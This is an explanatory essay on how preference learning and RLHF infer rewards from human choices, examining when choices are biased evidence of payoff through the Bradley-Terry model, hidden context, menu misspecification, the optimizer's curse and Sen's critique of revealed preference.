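# The unbiased-payoff assumption in preference learning

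## How machines learn rewards from human choices

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their choices. Its best-known use is in training chatbots. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to treat a mild burn and sees two answers side by side. The user clicks on answer A, and the system records that A is better than B for this question. An algorithm uses many thousands of these records to work out a numerical score for answers, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores. ChatGPT has collected choices from its users in this way. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on the method, reproduces one such pair, and the two answers are very close.

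When a user clicks on answer A instead of answer B, the system observes only a choice. The user may not have a preference for A, in the sense of judging it the better answer, since people also click on whatever loads first. Even a sincere preference for A doesn't show that A was good for the user. If A confidently recommends butter for a burn and B recommends cool running water, the user may prefer A and end up with a worse burn. The company that built the chatbot also has a design target, meaning whatever it wanted the click to measure. That might be medical accuracy, which need not match the user's preference or the user's good.

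Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. These differ in practice, and a record of choices is direct evidence only of revealed preferences.

In one of the field's founding datasets, people's choices depended on more than their own preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 hired contractors chose between answers to questions that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what each customer had wanted, and conceded that they could guess wrong. It also told them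 to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor shown the same pair of answers at both stages could therefore choose a different one each time without changing their mind about either.

The payoff, written r, is the quantity a learner is meant to recover from choices. It includes everything the chooser cares about in the options. Welfare, meaning how well the chooser's own life goes, is usually a large part of the payoff but seldom all of it.

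### From shopping baskets to random utility

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before chatbots existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that a shopper who buys basket A when basket B was also affordable has revealed a preference for A. He thought utility was no longer credible as a psychological quantity and wanted a theory of demand that did without it. His theory instead requires choices to be consistent, so a shopper who takes A when B is affordable must never take B when A is affordable. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite set of purchases meeting a similar condition can be described exactly as maximising some utility function. The function summarises the purchases, but it is a further claim that it measures how well off the shopper is, and Amartya Sen later attacked that claim.

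Real people are less consistent. They may choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday, which is a contradiction under a strict theory of revealed preference. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already offered an explanation in 1927. He proposed that each option produces an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, so people usually but not always choose the option with the stronger average impression. In 1959, Duncan Luce gave probabilistic choice an axiomatic basis. His axiom requires the odds of picking A rather than B to stay the same whatever other options are available. Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into economics in 1974, with applications such as the choice between car, bus and train. Writing in Access Magazine, he credited Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. In the resulting theory, called random utility, each option's utility is the sum of a systematic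 part and a random part, and people pick the option with the highest total.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists held that individual choice is intrinsically probabilistic. McFadden instead treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the random part to what the analyst cannot see about the person or the options.

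The same mathematics can describe noise in choices as inconsistency within one person or as unobserved differences between people, but the average means something different in each case. If one person is inconsistent, averaging many of their choices reveals a stable ranking. If people differ, nobody has made an error, and the average describes a population in which perhaps no single member holds the average view. Developers training chatbots rarely establish which kind of noise they have. For most InstructGPT comparisons, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgement, and when several contractors judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. We cannot tell from that figure alone how much of the other 27% was carelessness and how much was settled disagreement about what makes a good answer.

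### From a score and some noise to a probability

The central formula in modern preference learning is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. It can be derived from random utility in a few lines.

Give the two answers fixed scores r_A and r_B. At the moment of choice each score picks up a random disturbance, ε_A or ε_B, and the two disturbances are independent. The user picks A when

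r_A + ε_A > r_B + ε_B

which is the same as saying that ε_B is less than ε_A + d, where d = r_A − r_B. Everything now depends on the shape of the noise. Thurstone used the bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model uses the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided relative of it, for which the chance of a disturbance below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Its main attraction is that the algebra comes out clean. Hold ε_A fixed for a moment and write t for e^(−ε_A). The chance that ε_B falls below ε_A + d is then exp(−t·e^(−d)). As ε_A varies, t follows an exponential distribution with density e^(−t), so averaging over t gives

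P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) · exp(−t·e^(−d)) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose r_A is 2 and r_B is 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that users will pick A about 73 times in 100. A learner does the reverse, estimating the gap from the picks by taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), which is about 1. The same arithmetic works for whole systems. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model, its predecessor, 85% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.7. When GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, the figure fell to 71%, a gap of about 0.9.

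Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, because predictions depend on the gaps between scores rather than their absolute levels. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant. A 73% win rate, for example, could come from two excellent answers or two dreadful ones. Predictions also depend on how noisy people's choices are. In the formula P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), β is choice precision, or how reliably people pick the higher-scoring option. With a gap of 1, the win rate is 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2, while at β = 0 it is 50% because choices are random. Most training code leaves β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 and measuring scores in units set by the noise.

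### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. For a simulated robot doing a backflip, it is hard to write a formula for the reward, and no person can demonstrate the movement in the robot's body. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided both problems by having people compare examples of the system's behavior. Their method became what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

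Three processes ran at the same time. The robot acted, and a standard algorithm adjusted its behaviour to raise the reward currently predicted for it. The system cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the robot's behaviour and sent them to a person, who marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network adjusted its predicted rewards so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the total reward in each clip, matched the person's answers as closely as possible. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach the robot a backflip.

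Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is obviously better. Since these mistakes favour neither clip, they pull the win rate toward one half without changing which clip comes out ahead, and a learner that knows the rate can correct for them. The model did not allow for mistakes biased in one direction. This omission seems reasonable enough for judging whether a simulated robot is moving as instructed, since the contractors had nothing at stake and could see everything that mattered.

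OpenAI's InstructGPT team carried the method over to language models, in three steps that became standard:

1. Contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The result is the base policy, the system's distribution over answers before any training against a reward.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of many further prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the team trained a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number, so that the difference between two numbers equals the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other.
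3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the base policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The lighter the penalty, the greater the optimisation strength, written λ.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the labellers who trained it. But the evaluation, like the training, relied on human choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. Success in such a test shows that the model fits their judgements, but not that those judgements capture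 what the designers care about. Labellers from outside the training group reduce this worry only if they do not share the group's leanings.

In 2026 developers train on automatic checks where an answer can be verified as right, as in mathematics or code. Where there is no right answer, according to Lambert, they use comparisons, and they still mostly reduce each one to a chosen and a rejected answer for the Bradley-Terry formula. Language models now make many of those comparisons in place of people, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) documents.

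The same inference is also used outside RLHF. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to find a reward function that would make a person's observed actions optimal, such as those of a driver in traffic. A recommender system that ranks videos by predicted clicks or viewing time treats what people watch as evidence of what is worth showing them. Neither method requires people to answer questions, but both assume that what people did shows what they wanted.

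### The assumption underneath

Nothing in the derivation above required r to be a payoff. The algebra goes through for any score at all. If users always lean toward the longer answer, the Bradley-Terry model will fit their clicks very well, and the number it recovers will be length. Reading the fitted number as payoff takes an additional premise, which has no settled name in the literature. Call it the unbiased-payoff assumption: people's choices differ from the payoff ranking only by errors that cancel over many choices. (This has nothing to do with what Stuart Armstrong calls an unbiased learning process in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, which is one where an agent cannot, through its own actions, shift what it should expect to learn about its reward.)

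In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out that any algorithm that learns rewards from human preferences must assume, explicitly or not, a model of how people get from their reward function to a stated preference. Their example is a car on a grid that loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 at the goal. Two people with the same values can disagree about which of two short drives is better if one compares them by points collected and the other by quality of driving. An algorithm that assumes the wrong method of comparison will get people's values wrong.

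Designers usually leave the unbiased-payoff assumption unstated. AI researchers often take rational choice theory for granted when they learn preferences from behaviour, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% let preferences stand in for values, while 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. The sample leans toward that result because the team gathered it from papers citing four well-known works, at least three of them on RLHF. The annotators also agreed on whether a paper defined values only about 75% of the time. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, the omission is widespread. Teaching materials can be more explicit. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, list as the "main assumption" of choice modelling that the utility a person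 gets from one item over another is a function of how often they choose it.

The assumption has a weaker, ordinal form and a stronger, cardinal form. In the ordinal form, users choose the option with the higher payoff more than half the time. If they pick A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, this form implies only that A has a higher payoff than B and C has a higher payoff than D. In the cardinal form, choice frequencies also indicate the size of the payoff difference, so C's lead over D is about twice A's lead over B.

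RLHF needs the cardinal form because it trades gains on some questions against losses on others. For example, a chatbot might have to use either a breezy or a cautious style for all ten questions in a medical set. On nine of them, 60% of users prefer the breezy answer, and on the tenth, 99% prefer the cautious one. Rankings alone favour the breezy style by nine questions to one. Under Bradley-Terry scores, the breezy style gains about 0.4 on each of the nine questions, or 3.6 in all, but loses 4.6 on the tenth. A system trained to maximise the average score will therefore choose the cautious style. The scores justify that choice only if a 99% majority really does reflect a payoff gap about eleven times as large as a 60% majority does.

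## The conditions under which choices are unbiased evidence of payoff

A 99% majority is evidence of a large payoff gap only if payoff caused the majority. Suppose users compare two answers to a medical question. Answer A is accurate and dry. Answer B is less accurate but warmer, and users favor warm answers by more than the warmth is worth to them. The warmth's value to them is part of the payoff, r. The excess is a choice bias, b, which does not average out. Flattery, habit and a wish to please could all produce such a bias. Payoff and bias add up to the decision score, s = r + b, and the choice depends on this score plus random noise.

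If the noise has the Gumbel shape, the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model goes through exactly as before, with s in place of r:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = σ((r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B))

With enough data, a learner that fits the model recovers the gap s_A − s_B, but the click record doesn't contain the information needed to separate that gap into payoff and bias.

Suppose A has a payoff of 1, B has a payoff of 0, and the lean toward B is 1.5. The decision scores are then 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so users choose B with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. The learner therefore scores B 0.5 above A, although A's payoff is higher by 1.

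More data makes this worse. The standard error of the learned gap falls from about 0.21 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000, so the estimate converges on 0.5 in B's favour and the learner becomes more confident in the wrong order. A learner that ranked the options by a single click would put A first 38% of the time, by luck, but with the majority of 101 clicks this would happen less than 1% of the time.

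With a bias of 0.6 instead of 1.5, the decision scores are 1 and 0.6. Users choose A 60% of the time, so the learned order is still correct, but the learned gap is 0.4 instead of 1. The order stays correct as long as the difference in bias is smaller than the difference in payoff. Pairs with similar payoffs are therefore the easiest to reverse. A bias of 0.6 toward the worse answer reverses every pair whose payoffs differ by less than 0.6.

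A bias that is equal for both options cancels out. If two chatbot answers are worth 1 and 0, and users overrate all chatbot answers by 1.5, the scores become 2.5 and 1.5, and the gap is still 1. But the bias cancels only among options that share it. If the same users were choosing between a chatbot's answer and a call to a doctor, their choice would be biased toward the chatbot by the full 1.5.

### What averaging removes

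Independent errors cancel as choices accumulate. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out what happens to the rest in a model of judges who score the same candidate. Each judge's error has a part that is fresh on every occasion and a part that stays with the judge, and some of the lasting part is common to all the judges. The common part passes through any average untouched. The part that varies between judges shrinks only as far as the judges differ. If σ² is its variance in one judge and ρ is the correlation between two judges' biases, the variance in the average of k judges is

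σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

which never falls below ρσ², however many judges join. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their random noise meanwhile falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel looks far more reliable than any member while being almost as biased. A developer who hires more contractors and trains them all on the same instructions should expect something similar.

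Biases that depend on an answer's position on the screen are easier to deal with than biases that depend on the answer itself. Suppose users favour whichever answer is on the left by 1.5, and A is better than B by 1. Users choose A σ(2.5) = 92% of the time when it is on the left and σ(−0.5) = 38% of the time when it is on the right. If the developer shuffles the positions and then ignores them, A wins 65% of comparisons and the learned gap is 0.62, so the order is right but the gap is too small. A learner that records the positions can recover the true gap of 1 by averaging the two log odds, 2.5 and −0.5. Sports statisticians handle home advantage similarly.

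This works because each answer appears on both sides. But an answer's length or tone stays the same in every comparison. Fang and colleagues explain that the model then includes the effect of such a fixed feature in the answer's score.

### Equal choice precision

Choices can mislead a learner even when nobody has any bias. Suppose A has a payoff of 2, B a payoff of 1 and C a payoff of 0. A is a long technical answer, and people who compare it with C skim, so their choice precision β is only 0.25. B is short, and people compare it with C carefully, at a precision of 1. The two win rates are

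A over C: σ(0.25 × 2) = σ(0.5) = 62%

B over C: σ(1 × 1) = σ(1) = 73%

Both majorities choose the option with the higher payoff. But a learner that assumes the same precision throughout infers a lead of 0.5 from the first and 1 from the second, and if the data never compare A with B directly, it ranks B first. The choices depend only on the product of precision and payoff gap, so a large gap that people judge carelessly can produce the same choices as a small gap that they judge well.

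Direct comparisons of A and B would at least let the learner detect that something was wrong, because most people would choose A over B at any precision above zero, whereas the learned scores predict that only 38% would. However, Bradley-Terry models do not require direct comparisons. Fang and colleagues note that the scores are determined once a chain of comparisons links every option to every other, and with many options comparing every pair is too expensive, so large datasets usually leave out most pairs. Chatbot users compare two answers to the same question, so nobody compares an answer about burns with an answer about tax. If people judge answers about burns more carefully, the burn scores come out on a larger scale than the tax scores, but training treats the two scales as the same.

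Careless clicks can cause the same problem even when they favour neither side. In the earlier example, 60% of users preferred the breezy answer on nine questions and 99% preferred the cautious one on the tenth. If every user clicks at random 10% of the time, the error rate that Christiano's team assumed and corrected for in its robot experiments, the 60% majorities fall to 59% and the 99% majority falls to about 94%. The breezy style's total lead on the nine questions then falls from 3.6 to about 3.3, while its loss on the tenth falls from 4.6 to 2.8. Without the correction, a system trained on these clicks would choose the breezy style, even though every majority still favours the same answer as before, because random clicks shrink large gaps much more than small ones.

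### Choosers who can be pooled

Most datasets combine the choices of many people. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from A compared with B, and the other 40% gain 5 from B compared with A. Everyone picks the answer that is better for them. A wins the vote 60 to 40, so the learner scores A about 0.4 higher than B. But the mean payoff across all users is 1.4 higher for B, because 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

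*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data the learner sees. This can include the chooser's identity, their mood and the instructions they were following. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the low-income minority badly.

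What the learner ends up with in such cases has an exact description. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins against the available options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks options by their Borda counts, given unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. The reason is that the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores have to line up in the order of total wins. (The proof also covers the common practice of adding a small penalty that keeps scores from growing too large.)

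This order agrees with mean payoff when individual deviations from the mean are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each option, with a mild restriction on the shape of that distribution. Thurstone's bell-curve noise meets this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't because the grant matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

One might hope that the order is safe as long as every majority favours the option with the higher mean payoff. Siththaranjan and colleagues disprove this with three options:

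- A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the other 40%, a mean of 6.
- B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the remaining 10%, who are among those with no use for A. Its mean is 2.8.
- C is worth 2 to everyone.

Suppose A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 90%. In each pair, the majority chooses the option with the higher mean payoff. But A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, and B wins (40 + 90)/2 = 65%, so the learner ranks B first. B's average is higher because B beats a weak option, C, very reliably, which is little evidence of how B compares with A.

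People who know the rule can exploit it. If the 60% who like A best falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 35% and A comes first. The Borda count is well known in voting theory for rewarding this kind of misreporting. Choices made to exploit the rule are not straightforward evidence of what the chooser values.

Pooling users' choices can also produce majorities that no set of scores fits. Suppose a third of users rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three options the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split in every comparison.

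The Borda count is a biased measure of payoff because, in effect, it replaces each person's payoff from an option with the share of other options that the person likes less. An answer gets the same credit from someone whose life it would save as from someone who finds it marginally the best of ten. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave learners options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number. Each option from 0.8 upward had an equal chance of being worth double its number or nothing, so its mean payoff was still its own number. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the mean payoff. The Borda count ranks option 0.9, which is worth 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise, level with an option that is always worth 0.4.

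Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants. Comparing one person's payoff of 5 with another's payoff of 1 assumes a common scale, which choices do not provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that favoring people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a designer who would rather go by how many people prefer each option should do so deliberately, and training toward the highest average score treats the scores as if they measured mean payoff. When context is hidden, no algorithm can in general recover even the order of mean payoffs from comparisons alone.

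The team also tested hidden context in Anthropic's chatbot dataset, in which people judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each kind of judgement and on the mixture, then tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on the mixture in 25%. The experiment demonstrates the effect more than it measures ordinary practice, because the team had to hide which standard applied. A model could infer the standard from the prompts in the original data, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. The prompts would also give no clue if contractors interpreted the same instructions differently.

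### A menu the learner knows

A choice is evidence about the options a person turned down as well as the one they took, so the learner has to know which options were turned down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

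Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four 20-by-20 grids. The routes varied in length and in how much lava they crossed, and reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Each simulated person picked the best route from their own menu of routes. A simulated robot then estimated what the person valued, using a Bradley-Terry-type formula, but it assumed a different menu. They measured regret, the true reward that the robot lost compared with one that knew the right menu.

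The median regret was zero for every type of wrong menu, since a slightly mistaken belief often leads to the same route. The averages varied widely:

- When the best route was on both menus, and each menu also contained routes that the other lacked, average regret was about zero (−0.001).
- When the robot's menu contained everything on the person's menu and also a better route that the person did not have, average regret was 0.23.
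- When the robot again assumed a better route that the person did not have, but was also missing some of the person's real options, average regret was 2.06. That is roughly the value of reaching the goal, and the worst single case cost 24.7.

The last result comes from a case in which the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants, even though the person chooses perfectly. Suppose the person has only two terrible routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's assumed menu leaves out the other terrible route, the chosen route may be the longest on the menu and have the most lava. The robot then infers that the person prefers lava and long routes.

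In the same study, assuming the wrong menu could also be harmless on average. Suppose a person would pick the same route from either of two menus, X and Y. If the robot loses some payoff by assuming X when the truth is Y, it gains the same amount by assuming Y when the truth is X. When the two mistakes are equally likely, they cancel and expected regret is zero. But there is no reason to expect this symmetry in actual human oversights. When Freedman and colleagues modelled a more realistic oversight, in a fifth grid where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, regret was 0.67.

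They suggest that designers should lean toward assuming large menus, to make the catastrophic case less likely. This advice has a drawback, because the assumed menu was already too large in both the peanut example and the fifth grid. All of this evidence comes from small simulated worlds, mostly with random menus, so the effect sizes should not be generalized. The reversal, however, follows from the logic of the inference and could occur in any setting.

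In chatbot training, asking people to compare two answers has an advantage over observing their behavior, because both options are shown to the user and recorded. The record doesn't show whether the user read both answers in full. A video service has a harder problem, because it can record which videos it displayed but not which ones a viewer noticed.

Even when the learner knows every option on the menu, choices can mislead it if some options are near-duplicates. This is because standard reward models assume Luce's axiom, which says that adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the choice probabilities of the others. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a population in which 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. When people choose between one answer of each kind, they split 60 to 40 and the learner ranks the two kinds correctly. When they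 choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the 60% split evenly between the first two, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40. The learner then scores the less popular kind higher by ln(40/30), or about 0.29.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a real reward model and a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators and chose an answer written by GPT-4 over one by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of tests when it was trained on pairs, but in fewer than 50%, worse than guessing, when it was trained on menus with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. The effect grows as the base policy improves, because more of the answers on each menu are then of the popular kind. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, avoids this problem.

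### The optimizer's curse

The problems so far arose because the learner failed to model something in the choices. A subtler problem arises even when people's valuations are unbiased. Suppose a diner is choosing between two restaurants that would be equally good. The diner's estimate of each is right on average, with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the diner chooses the restaurant with the higher estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.56 on average.

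The larger of two errors equals their average plus half the distance between them. For two independent standard normal errors, the expected average is zero and the expected distance is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the larger error is about 0.56 in expectation. The diner's errors average out over the restaurants they consider, but the errors for the restaurants they visit are positive on average, because overestimating a restaurant makes them more likely to visit it.

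James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their examples, in which the overstatement grows to 0.85 with three equal options and 1.54 with ten. It also gives a short proof that covers options of unequal value. The option the chooser picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option and a true value no higher, so its overstatement is at least as large. The truly best option's estimate is unbiased, so its average overstatement is zero, and the average overstatement of the picked option therefore cannot be negative.

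The curse weakens as the options move apart, because estimation errors are then less likely to change which one is chosen. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these overestimates in place of the 0.22 and 0.05 that a simulation error had produced in the original paper. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the diner overrates all restaurants equally on hungry days, the mistake does not affect which one they pick.

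A Bradley-Terry learner avoids the diner's version of the curse because it uses only the record of which option won. Two equally good restaurants would each win half the time, which correctly implies a gap of zero. The curse returns if the learner treats the valuation behind a choice as accurate, for example by assuming that what people were willing to pay for the things they bought is what those things were worth to them. It also returns when a developer compares learned scores and picks the highest, since those scores also contain errors. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the problem in randomised experiments, separates two kinds of harm. The decision maker's loss from a bad choice depends only on which option they picked, and the inflated estimate of that option's value is a distinct error. Selection of this kind therefore distorts the size of the estimate but doesn't make the choice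 any worse than the noise had already made it.

If ten candidate answers have scores with an error variance of 1, and their true values vary as much as the errors do, Arbuzov's formula gives an overstatement of about 1.1 for the top scorer. The formula counts all error, including any bias that differs from one answer to another. More data would reduce the random error but not the bias, so the search would still favour answers that people overrate. Good performance on past data offers limited protection against overstatement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is arbitrarily accurate on historical data, yet predicts a large gain from its recommended decision when the actual gain is zero. The recommended decision lies in a region where the data are sparse and the model is wrong. Training a chatbot against a reward model is the same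 kind of search on a far larger scale.

### Which form of the assumption fails

A learner can rank options wrongly even when every majority is right and only the cardinal form of the unbiased-payoff assumption fails. This is because the learner uses the sizes of some majorities to infer the order of options that people rarely or never compared directly.

| Condition | Case in which it fails | Form broken | Learned order |
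|---|---|---|---|
| Bias is equal for all options | Bias of 0.6 toward B, against a payoff gap of 1 | Cardinal | Right |
| Bias is equal for all options | Bias of 1.5 toward B, against a payoff gap of 1 | Both | Wrong |
| Choice precision is equal in all comparisons | A beats C by 2 at precision 0.25, and B beats C by 1 at precision 1 | Cardinal | Wrong if nobody compares A with B |
| Choosers can be pooled | 60% gain 1 from A and 40% gain 5 from B | Both, if payoff means the average over people | Wrong |
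| Choosers can be pooled | Three options with every majority right, but B wins more comparisons overall | Cardinal | Wrong |
| The learner knows the menu | A shopper overlooks the cheaper peanuts | Both | Wrong |
| Near-duplicates do not split the vote | Two popular answers and one unpopular answer on the same menu | Both, on menus of three or more | Wrong |
| Nobody takes the valuation of a chosen option at face value | Two equal options, with the chosen one overstated by 0.56 | Cardinal | Unaffected |

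## Choosing for reasons other than one's own welfare

A person can know what would be best for them and deliberately do something else. Someone who spends Saturday driving an elderly neighbour to hospital, when they would have had a better day at the beach, has not made a mistake. Observing a hundred more Saturdays would not average out the difference between what this person chooses and what is good for them.

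Whether that difference is a choice bias depends on which payoff the learner wants. Write w for what an option does for the chooser's own life, and c for everything else the chooser cares about in it, such as a promise or another person's health. The decision score is then

s = w + c + b

If a learner is meant to estimate everything a person cares about, its target is r = w + c, where w is the person's own welfare and c is their concern for others. Driving a neighbour to hospital instead of going to the beach is good evidence of this r. If the learner is meant to estimate welfare alone, its target is r = w, and c distorts the choice data just as a weakness for flattery would. Suppose the drive is worse for the driver than the beach by 1, but concern for the neighbour adds 2. The driver then chooses the drive 73% of the time, and the welfare learner infers that the drive is better for the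 driver by 1 when it is actually worse by 1.

### Sympathy and commitment

In two papers from the 1970s, Amartya Sen argued against inferring people's welfare from their choices. The better known, *Rational Fools* (1977), distinguishes three motives, which Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Self-interested people pursue their own welfare and consider only the goods they enjoy themselves. With sympathy, a person's welfare also rises and falls with the fortunes of others. Commitment is a reason for acting that does not depend on the person's own welfare. In Sen's example, if news of torture makes you ill and you act to stop it, that is sympathy. If the news leaves you feeling no worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment.

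Choices made from sympathy are still linked to the chooser's own welfare, because sympathetic people feel better when the other person does. Sen called such behaviour egoistic in an important sense. Commitment breaks this link, most plainly when someone picks an option they expect to leave them worse off than another they could have had. Sen also included choices that happen to be best for the chooser, as long as the person would have chosen the same option even if it were not best for them. A nurse who stays on a ward out of duty may also enjoy the work, but if they would have stayed anyway, their staying is little evidence that they enjoy it.

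Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites his friend to choose, then complains that it is unfair when the friend takes the large apple. The friend asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the friend replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The reply would be a good one if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then enjoy his friend's pleasure in the large one. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of manners while wanting the large one, but a record of his choices would show the small apple under either motive.

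People who break a commitment often feel guilty, so keeping it partly serves their own welfare. But keeping it is better for them overall only if the guilt would outweigh whatever they gave up, and there is no reason to think it always does. Many people would also refuse a pill that removed the guilt and left them free to break the commitment, which is hard to explain if their aim was to avoid guilt.

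Sen's earlier paper, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), sharpens the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners serve five years each. If both follow a code against informing, they serve one year each. An observer who infers preferences from their behaviour would then have to conclude, wrongly, that each prisoner, given the other's silence, prefers a year in prison to freedom. Both prisoners are better off by their own self-interested standards because their behaviour misrepresents those standards.

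### The last piece of fruit

Good manners can also lead a person to make choices that fit no single ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives a version of Sen's example in which a guest named Erna can have the last apple in the bowl or no dessert. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if the bowl had also held an orange.

Erna's behaviour violates a basic consistency condition called property α. Someone who would pick the apple from a large menu should still pick it when an option they wouldn't have taken is removed. Erna would not have taken the orange, yet removing it changes her choice. No fixed ranking of apple, orange and nothing fits her choices at both dinners.

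Suppose the apple is worth 1 to Erna and taking nothing is worth 0, but she assigns a penalty of 3 to taking the last piece of fruit. On the short menu the apple's score is −2, so she takes it only 12% of the time, which is odds of about 7 to 1 against. With the orange in the bowl the penalty disappears, and the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of the apple over nothing. Luce's axiom requires the two odds to be equal. A learner trained only on her choices at dinners with one apple left would infer that she dislikes apples.

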